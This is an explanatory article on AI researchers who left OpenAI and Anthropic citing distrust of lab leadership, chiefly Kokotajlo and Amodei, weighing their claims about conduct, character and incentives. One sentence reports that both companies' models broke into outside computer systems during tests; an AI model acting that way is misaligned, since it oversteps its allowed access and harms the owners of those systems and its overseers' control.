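# Lost confidence in frontier lab leadership as a stated reason for resigning

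## What it means to resign over lost confidence in a lab's leaders

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says in his online profile that he quit due to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several other researchers have given similar reasons for leaving OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. Both are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. These researchers say they no longer trust the company, or the people who run it, with a technology they consider dangerous.

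Most of the best-known statements came out of OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo belonged to its governance team, which studied policy, forecasting and the company's own decisions about advanced AI. William Saunders and Jan Leike, who also left that year, worked on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Leike wrote of a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities that had "reached a breaking point". Anthropic largely escaped such criticism for some time. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021 and have long presented it as the more safety-minded company. Then in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher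 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) sets that statement beside the earlier ones from OpenAI. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company in October with an essay criticising its culture, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* summarises. In November Shaya Zarkesh, who had quit Anthropic about three months before, published an open letter to his former colleagues.

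### Why staff have to trust the leadership

At a frontier lab, a few people decide which models to train, when to release them and what safeguards to require. Much of the information outsiders would need to check those decisions is secret. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the labs' best-kept secrets include the lineage of their base models and the models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. The public may even learn about a training run late and have only the company's word for it. When OpenAI told reporters on 8 September 2026 about a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, the model had already been in training for eleven days.

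Few outside rules existed when most of these people left. In January 2025 one departing OpenAI researcher could only hope that the labs would be candid about the regulation they needed, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was still promising to introduce a bill that would pause AI development. The companies' own promises filled part of the gap, but companies can withdraw them. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), a report on Coxon, noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. The pledge had been part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will have in place as its models grow more capable. In a response to Robinson quoted by Mint, OpenAI said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That may well be true, but it still leaves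 OpenAI to decide when to slow down.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account in organisational research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. On this account, people can cooperate without trust where some outside control would punish deceit. An aircraft mechanic who doubts his managers, for example, can still rely on the inspector. A safety researcher at OpenAI in 2024 had much less outside control to rely on and so had to depend more on trust. Losing trust in the leadership therefore took away most of what made staying reasonable.

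### Conduct, character and incentives

Distrust can rest on quite different grounds. Suppose a mechanic quits a garage and tells her friends that the manager charged a customer for brake pads nobody fitted. She is making a conduct claim, which is a claim that a particular person or company did a particular thing. The invoice, the stock records and an inspection of the brakes can confirm it, and finding new pads on the car would refute it.

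She might instead say that the manager is dishonest. This is a judgment about his character, probably formed from many small things, such as a story that changed between Monday and Thursday or the way he talks about customers after they leave. Sometimes one telling act is enough. No single document proves a judgment like this. It gains support when people who had separate dealings with the manager describe the same pattern, and it loses support if he turns out to have kept promises that cost him money. Fair-minded colleagues who have watched him for a year can still disagree about whether he is honest.

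Or she might make an incentive judgment: the garage pays commission on every part it sells, so any manager, however decent, will end up selling people parts they do not need. It is easy to confirm that the garage pays commission, but harder to show that commission has this effect. Useful evidence would include whether garages that pay a flat wage sell fewer parts, and whether the next manager also starts selling people parts they do not need. A manager who kept turning down commission for years would be evidence against her claim.

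The statements from the labs mix these grounds, and the same event can support all of them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge, for example, is a matter of conduct, which anyone can confirm by comparing two versions of the policy. A suspicious reader could conclude that the leaders never meant the pledge, which would be a judgment of their character. Zarkesh attributes the withdrawal to competitive pressure. The documents don't establish why the company withdrew the pledge, so someone who resigns over such an event can be right about what happened and wrong about why. Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is a complaint about carelessness, but that Anthropic's understand the danger and are "locked in a race to get there first".

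### Where the standard model of trust fits badly

Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a person influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. Some evidence shows that this model applies to employees' trust in top management. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed one organisation's staff for 14 months. They found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised trust in top management, and that perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted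 for the link. The study concerned performance appraisal, which is very different from superhuman AI, but it examined the same relationship between employees and leaders.

Character judgments fit this model fairly easily. Calling a leader dishonest or insincere means denying their integrity, and claims about conduct often serve as the evidence, since people infer integrity partly from whether words match deeds. Carelessness is harder to classify because it may also involve ability or benevolence.

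Judgments about a lab's incentives do not fit the standard model of trust, in which benevolence should raise trust. Zarkesh writes that he is confident that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is at bottom "driven by an immense care for the world", and that the company selects for altruistic people, but he finds the company's net effect on the world hard to justify. He argues that if you believe your company is likelier than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes a moral cause. Compromises on safety that keep it ahead become easier to defend, and any decision that might let it fall behind needs a very strong justification. The company also has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of them would weaken the case for its own speed. In this account, benevolence helps to produce the behaviour that Zarkesh objects to.

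The case does not fit the model easily. Integrity requires principles that the observer accepts, and Zarkesh no longer accepts the principle that Anthropic must stay at the frontier. But he does not doubt that the people who hold it are sincere, so "lacks integrity" would be a strange description of them. Ability fits better. Mayer and colleagues describe a mentor whose skills stay constant but who becomes less able to help his protégé after a change at the top of the firm. A lab leader who wants to go slowly might similarly lack the power to do it. They also describe a middle manager whose decisions look inconsistent until his staff learn that he was following orders from above and stop questioning his integrity. An incentive judgment excuses a leader in much the same way, but the excuse is weaker because nobody orders a chief executive to race. Competitors and investors make it hard to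 stop, and how much that excuses a leader is open to argument.

More fundamentally, the fit is poor because the 1995 model deals with trust in an identifiable party who acts by choice. In the paper's example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. The more completely competition determines what a lab does, the more the lab resembles the weather, and the less sense it makes to ask whether its leaders deserve trust. Kokotajlo's line has a trace of this too, since the "it" he lost confidence in is a company.

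### Statements about the future

Mayer and colleagues observe that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?" Kokotajlo lost confidence that his lab would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, which had not arrived when he left. All the lost-confidence statements are partly forecasts like this. The people who resigned saw how leaders acted in ordinary company life, such as during a launch or a change of policy, and inferred how the same leaders would act when the stakes and the pressure were far greater.

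The inference has some merit, since people reasonably treat consistency in past actions as a guide to integrity, and a pressure strong enough to change a small decision ought to weigh more heavily on a large one. But trust is specific to a domain, and an assessment of someone's ability at one task may not apply to a different one. A leader who hurries a chatbot to market might slow down for a system that frightens him. The record of 2026 partly supports both views. After their models broke into outside computer systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps to pause training, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training its next, stronger model before the end of the summer.

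It is also unclear when such a forecast can be tested, because definitions of AGI differ. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On those estimates, a prediction made in 2024 might not be tested for two decades. People who believe that a failure could be catastrophic will not want to wait that long, so they act on evidence that would not satisfy a court. A forecast based on leaders' incentives, unlike one based on their character, can also stop applying if those incentives change. If the labs agreed on a common pace, as Zarkesh hopes, the same leaders might behave quite differently with no change in their character.

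### Which resignations count

A resignation belongs to this type if the person who left gives distrust of the company or its leaders as a reason, even if it is not the only one. Zarkesh's resignation qualifies, since he says he left "in part" because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. A resignation does not qualify if the only reason given is fear of the technology.

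Steven Adler's departure shows the difference. Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems. On 27 January 2025, he announced on X that he had left in late 2024. In the post, which Nolan quotes, Adler said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible faced rivals who could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up.

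That last step is an argument about incentives, and it makes Adler a borderline case of resigning over lost confidence in a lab's leaders. He falls outside the category because he does not accuse OpenAI or the people running it of wrongdoing. He describes a trap that holds every lab, including a well-meaning one, and does not say that he left because he had stopped trusting his own. Coxon describes much the same race but also says that two named companies are acting irresponsibly.

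The trust model helps explain why the two reasons are separate. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person weighs trust in the other party against the perceived risk of the situation, and takes the risk only while trust is greater. A researcher can therefore decide to leave because trust in the leaders has fallen, or because the technology has come to look more dangerous while their opinion of the leaders has stayed the same. Fear of the technology does not always lead to resignation, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's post by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Nolan, and he was still working there when he wrote it.

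Mrinank Sharma is a harder case, but he does not meet the test as stated because he did not name distrust of anyone as his reason for leaving. He left Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the "world is in peril" from AI and a series of other crises, and that he wanted to write and to study poetry. Global News also quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That could be read as a complaint about Anthropic, but "our" includes Sharma himself, and he said he was proud of his work there.

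The test also excludes people whose distrust others have only inferred. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Leike and left the same year as Leike, was reportedly a driving force behind the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023. He has not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, so his resignation does not count. Because people who leave may keep their distrust private, public statements are a poor measure of how widespread it was. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were already gone.

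## Dario Amodei's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Distrust of OpenAI's leaders helped split the company more than three years before the 2024 resignations. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice president of research. Amodei had joined in 2016 and led the work on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. His sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy, left around the same time, along with Jack Clark, the researcher Chris Olah and several others. Together they founded Anthropic. By June 2021, at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the siblings there, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

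### The first explanations

In public the parting was friendly. Altman thanked Amodei for four and a half years of work and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new venture. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million of funding and a plan to build AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. But Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a Financial Times report from the same day, in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

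Amodei still accused nobody in July 2023, when Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked him at a conference why he had left. In Fortune's transcript, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he describes a group inside OpenAI that held two beliefs more strongly than most people there. One was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. The other was that computing power alone would not give a model its values, so developers also needed to do alignment or safety research. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together", he said. He mentions trust only among the people who left. On this answer alone, his departure would not count as a resignation over lost confidence.

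### What he said in 2025 and 2026

Two years later he gave a much harsher reason. On the *Big Technology* podcast of 30 July 2025, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had started a company because those he had worked for did not seem to be run for the good they could do. They had a story about doing good, which they often used in recruiting, but he came to see that the "story was not sincere" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). Kantrowitz then named OpenAI, and Amodei accepted that it was the company they were discussing. Lichtenberg (2025) points out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei did not mention Altman directly.

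Amodei had directed about half of OpenAI's computing power during the GPT-3 project, and he believes that safety and capability work are hard to separate. Kantrowitz argued that the person building the most advanced models was in the best position to make them safe, and that OpenAI would go on building them without him. Amodei replied that training a model gives you no control over whether the company releases it, or over how the company governs itself, handles personnel and presents itself to the outside world. He added that if you work for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person", you're "just contributing to something bad."

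The Decoder summarized the decisions Amodei had in mind as governance, safety studies and release strategies. Amodei himself spoke of "when to study things internally" and what kind of work to do on systems, which is broader than safety studies. He also included the claims a company makes about how it operates with respect to society, which relate most directly to honesty. But he was listing kinds of decisions outside his control, and he did not identify any release as premature or any public claim as false.

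Lack of control is a weak reason to leave by itself, since the head of research at almost any company lacks control over the same things. A researcher who believes the leaders are sincere can still hope to persuade them. Clark told Kantrowitz, in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), that the group had spent half its time trying to convince others of its views. If the leaders are insincere, that effort is largely wasted, because they may agree and then do something else. Amodei's argument for leaving therefore depends on his judgment of the leaders' character.

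In June 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei what he had disagreed with OpenAI about. He said that there had been disagreements over safety, but that many of them were valid, people at Anthropic disagree with him too, and disagreement was not enough to make him leave. What made it very hard to continue was feeling that "you can't trust someone" and that "their values are not what they say they are". He also spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", according to a transcript of the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, he came close to saying outright that the leaders lacked integrity, and he had no complaint about their ability.

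Bloomberg had released a shorter cut of the interview a week earlier. In the transcript of that version, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Amodei still says that he felt they were not honest, but his mention of disturbing patterns is missing. That phrase is the closest he comes in his answer to a claim about conduct, because a pattern of behaviour consists of acts. Even in the long version, he describes none of those acts. He said he was at peace with each company going its own way and that the market and public opinion would decide who won, though neither is a good test of whether his former colleagues told the truth.

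Amodei does not distrust all of his rivals. When Chang asked how the public could expect competing chief executives to cooperate on existential risk, he answered that some were more trustworthy than others. He named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom he had known for 15 years and whose company exchanges safety ideas with Anthropic. Hassabis also runs a lab in the same race, backed by a large corporation. If Amodei blamed competition and money for what went wrong at OpenAI, he would have reason to distrust Hassabis too. His remedy does rely on incentives, however, because he wants the trustworthy companies to adopt common standards so that the others look bad unless they follow.

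### The acts he leaves out

Journalists have reported some of the conduct that Amodei does not describe. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he objected to Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal and to Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, which they realised only when it was too late. He considered this immoral behaviour that could endanger humanity, rather than a technology executive's ordinary manoeuvring.

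A Wall Street Journal reconstruction, republished by To Vima (2026), is more specific. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin based it on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They report that Amodei first considered quitting after a late 2017 discussion in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments. Asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason. The episode explains some of his alarm but does little to support a charge of dishonesty, because Brockman appears to have been open about the idea.

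Two other episodes bear on Altman's honesty. In early 2018 Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had no faith in the leadership of Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Amodei soon learned from Brockman that Altman had also told the pair they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the promises conflicted. They were in tension, since people who can fire the chief executive have considerable power over him, but Altman could still answer that the right to fire him did not put anyone else in charge.

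The second episode took place a few months after November 2019. Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of working against him behind his back by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. When they denied it, he said he had heard it from another senior executive. Daniela Amodei brought in that executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. If this account is accurate, Altman said something false about a conversation that had just taken place, and the claim about his conduct is as clear as any in this history. But by this account, only Altman and the Amodeis heard the first half of the exchange, and the report gives no document or recording that would settle who is right.

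Much of the rest of the story concerns power and credit. Amodei was angry that Brockman and Altman did not keep him informed about a meeting with Barack Obama, and he felt that Altman underplayed his contributions. He refused to let Brockman work on the language models and got his way, so he had more influence inside OpenAI than his answer to Kantrowitz suggests. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

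Those terms suggest that Amodei no longer trusted his chief executive and wanted a way around him, but they are also consistent with his wanting more power. Kantrowitz reports that some people at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a route to controlling the company. Amodei could have had both motives, since someone who believes that a dishonest person is running a dangerous project has good reason to want control of it.

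### His private notes

Amodei was blunter in his private notes. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation that drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Sutskever. The magazine's reporters called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Tech Brew quotes a line from Amodei's notes: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

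That line names the person Amodei avoids naming in interviews about his departure. Semafor describes the notes as the work of OpenAI staff who later left to found their own companies, which would mean that Amodei had reached his judgment before he had a rival company to promote. The notes are good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right, since a person in a long office feud can also write unfair things in private.

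In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei gave a different sort of reason. According to the Journal, he divided AI companies into market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. An honest leader could disagree with him about that ratio, so the memo shows a real dispute over strategy alongside the distrust. The strategic dispute is the side of the split that Amodei presented in 2023.

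By early 2026 Amodei was making the accusation to his own staff. After OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, he called the deal "safety theater" in a message to employees, according to The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026). The Journal quotes a Slack post in which he called OpenAI "mendacious" and wrote of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Fortune reported on 6 March that he had apologised for a leaked memo calling OpenAI's staff "gullible".

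### How much weight the account can bear

Amodei was well placed to judge OpenAI's leadership. He had spent more than four years at the company, ran its most important project and, under the terms of his November 2019 promotion, reported directly to Altman. He gave up a senior post to act on his judgment, and about ten colleagues left too.

But he now has much to gain from the judgment. The Journal reports that Anthropic's staff refer internally to a strategy of branding the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has likened OpenAI to a tobacco company. Fortune reported in October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, that its seven co-founders shared a stake worth about $200 billion. His public language also grew harsher as the two companies became closer competitors. The private notes make it unlikely that he invented the distrust for commercial reasons,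 but they do not explain why he voiced it when he did. He may have held back in 2021 and 2023 out of courtesy to a former employer, and may have spoken more openly since because the companies are rivals.

In response to the 2025 interview, an OpenAI spokesperson told Kantrowitz that the company's choices about partners, releases and fundraising were by now "standard across the industry", and that Anthropic made the same ones. The comparison has some merit. Anthropic has taken $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and Coxon and Zarkesh later left it with doubts about its course. Amodei's own record would count against him if he had objected simply to OpenAI taking a large company's money and selling products. But the comparison does not answer his charge of dishonesty, because two companies can make the same deal without both being honest about it.

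Brockman explains the split differently. He remembers a debate in 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, in which he wanted to tell the whole American public what was coming and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. According to the Journal, Brockman came to see this as a core difference in philosophy between the two companies. Altman's reported comment about Anthropic is milder than anything Amodei says about him. Bloomberg's narrator quotes Altman as saying "I mostly trust them as a company", though he was not responding to the charge of dishonesty.

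Amodei's stated reason for leaving is a judgment about the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. He has publicly described so little of their conduct that OpenAI has no specific claim to refute and outsiders have little to check. A better test is whether people who dealt with Altman separately reached the same view. Fortune (2025) reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, both questioned Altman's suitability around the time of his dismissal in 2023. Sutskever's agreement is stronger evidence than an Anthropic co-founder's would be, because he had not been an ally of Amodei's and was one of the two men Amodei had wanted Altman not to put in charge.

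## Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, more than a year after Amodei and his colleagues left, so he took no part in their quarrels with Altman and Brockman. According to his online profile, he had given up a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study where AI may lead. At OpenAI he worked on the governance team, which he calls the policy research team in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The company asked him to forecast AI progress.

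In an earlier job, Kokotajlo had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, but he moved the date much closer after seeing how quickly AI was improving. By June 2024, when he spoke to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for an article that the NZ Herald republished, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", which meant spending more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks instead of rushing to build better models. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but not much changed. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi sees this as part of a pattern of Altman telling people what they want to hear. Hao reports the same complaint from Amodei. Kokotajlo dealt with Altman separately, so his account adds some support, but not much, because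 Altman may have agreed sincerely and then put other things first. Altman could also have counted the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023, as the change Kokotajlo wanted.

### How he worded his reasons

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He told his team in an email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He wrote that neither the world nor the company was ready, and that he feared "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". He gave a shorter version of this explanation on his profile at LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and Gizmodo quoted it when reporting his departure.

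In May, Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined OpenAI with substantial hope that it would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, but that it slowly became clear to many employees that this would not happen. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* quotes him as saying that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

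On 4 June he posted a longer statement on X, which thezvi reprints in full. He wrote that he had resigned because he no longer had confidence that "the company would behave responsibly" in trying to build AGI. He had hoped that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but it "never made this pivot". In Roose's article he said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there".

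Kokotajlo said he distrusted OpenAI's leaders only in the Vox interview. He did not repeat that wording in his fullest statement a few weeks later, which suggests that the interview was not a step towards accusing Altman. The setting may explain the difference, since Vox was reporting on safety staff who had lost trust in Altman, and another insider described to it "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". According to The Decoder, Altman also faced accusations that he was manipulative and acted against his own public statements on safety. Kokotajlo's own words were milder. He doubted the leaders' "ability" to handle AGI responsibly, which literally refers to their competence or power rather than their honesty, though few people choose their words that carefully in an interview.

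The remedy depends on whether the problem lies with the company or its leaders. A new chief executive at OpenAI might fix a problem with the leaders, but would not have met the demand Kokotajlo made in June. He told Roose that "some sort of democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" should be in charge of the process, instead of a few private companies racing each other in secret.

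He described the loss as gradual, and the dates he gives support this. Goldman (2024) reports in the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* that his concerns about OpenAI's changing culture began before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and quickly reinstated him. He had already thought about leaving, and later wished he had done so then. The board reshuffle after Altman's return, in which three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, "sort of sealed the deal", but he stayed for about five more months. It is hard for a company to restore trust that has eroded over two years, because no single document or decision would be enough.

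### The acts he named

Kokotajlo has publicly described more of OpenAI's conduct than Amodei has, although some of his examples are vague. The table lists the acts he named in 2024.

| What Kokotajlo described | Where | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not shift resources to safety research as its models improved | Statement on X, June | OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record but gave no figures |
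| Altman agreed to a "pivot to safety" in 2023, and little changed | New York Times, June | A private conversation |
| Microsoft tested a new model in India without the joint safety board's approval, and the board let the wider rollout go ahead | New York Times, June | Microsoft denied it; later reporting supports most of it |
| OpenAI threatened to take departing staff's vested equity, and leaders who had approved the policy said they did not know about it | Statement on X, June | OpenAI did not dispute the terms; Altman said he had not known |
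| Altman and Brockman consolidated power after November 2023 | Fortune, August | The change of directors is public; Kokotajlo said he had no inside view of the rest |
| Communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what safety researchers could publish | Fortune, August | Kokotajlo's account |
| OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | Fortune, August | OpenAI's opposition was public; the dispute is over its motives |

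Kokotajlo came closest to alleging dishonesty when he spoke of leaders who "claim they didn't know". He called this "concerning" but did not say which leaders he meant or accuse any of them of lying. He also told Goldman that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI had felt a "chilling effect". That complaint would be serious if documents supported it, but the article gives no example of a paper that OpenAI held back or altered.

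Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition to the California bill "in some sense" a betrayal of a plan he remembered from 2022. As he recalled, people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry had planned to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, win voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then use the results as a template for legislation. He and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor about the company's opposition. It was a betrayal only if OpenAI's leaders had shared the plan, and they could have supported regulation in general but still thought this bill was a bad one.

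### The India test

The India test is the only item on the list that was an act by OpenAI's partner, Microsoft, and it was the most specific thing Kokotajlo told the Times. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. They also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment".

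Kokotajlo told Roose that safety protocols like this one rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2022, he said, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board then learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, but by his account it did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more broadly.

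Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this in the article that the NZ Herald carried, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it had tested its chatbot in India. OpenAI did not mention India in the statement that Roose quotes.

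Later reporting contradicts Shaw. Keach Hagey, one of the two Journal reporters who reconstructed Amodei's feud with Altman, published an excerpt from her book on Altman in March 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that an independent director learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) describes the test as the first use of the model outside OpenAI's controlled environment. All three accounts seem to rely on Hagey's reporting, so they amount to one source.

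In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022 and bypassed the joint board. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead.

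Kokotajlo had the central facts secondhand but appears to have been right about them, which is some reason to trust him on other matters. But the facts count against Microsoft at least as much as against OpenAI. If OpenAI advised against the test, its staff gave the kind of warning a safety process is meant to produce, and Microsoft ignored it. The stronger complaint against OpenAI is about what happened next. Hagey's reporting supports the claim that Altman kept the matter from his directors, but the evidence that the joint safety board then let the wider rollout go ahead is still mainly Kokotajlo's word.

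### What he was prepared to lose

When he resigned, Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He wrote on X that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up mattered more to them than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and the company accepted his decision.

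Kokotajlo told Roose that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME later put it at about $2 million. He told Vox that it would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. At the lower valuation, that would have left the family with at most $300,000 in other assets.

After Vox exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI said that it had never taken back a former employee's vested equity and never would. If the company has kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. But he made his choice before OpenAI gave that assurance, when he had good reason to expect that he would lose it.

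Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the agreement is strong evidence that he was sincere, because people do not usually risk most of their family's savings for a complaint they have made up. In this respect he is a better witness than Amodei, whose company benefits when people distrust OpenAI. The refusal is not evidence that OpenAI was irresponsible, since he would have been just as willing to risk the money if he had misjudged the company or the technology. He risked it to stay free to criticise OpenAI. If he had resigned over lost confidence but signed the agreement and kept quiet, outsiders could not have known how strongly he felt.

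According to The Decoder, the confidentiality terms Kokotajlo had accepted when OpenAI hired him still bound him despite his refusal. He could call OpenAI reckless, but he could not freely publish internal information that might show it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) objected that the India test was his "sole specific complaint" in the Times, and that Microsoft denied it. This is a little harsh, since he had also described his conversation with Altman, but the article did contain few details. Platformer allowed that confidentiality might be the reason. It may well be, but outsiders cannot credit him with evidence they have not seen.

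Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter, published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous process for raising such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They argued that a company's staff should be free to raise their concerns publicly until it had done so.

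Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He wrote that disclosing a lab's confidential information can be dangerous even with good intentions, and that the letter would let safety staff do it on their own judgment. He also said that people at the labs had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't disclose confidential information. His first point is fair, and even thezvi, who sympathised with the signatories, was not sure that the letter's demand to allow this was a good idea. His second point may be accurate for people working at OpenAI, but it does not fit what happened to people who left, since the agreement OpenAI presented to Kokotajlo would have stopped him from making even criticisms that contained no confidential information.

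### His count of departures

By August 2024 Kokotajlo was describing a wider loss of confidence. He told Goldman that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. "It's not been like a coordinated thing", he said, and he thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

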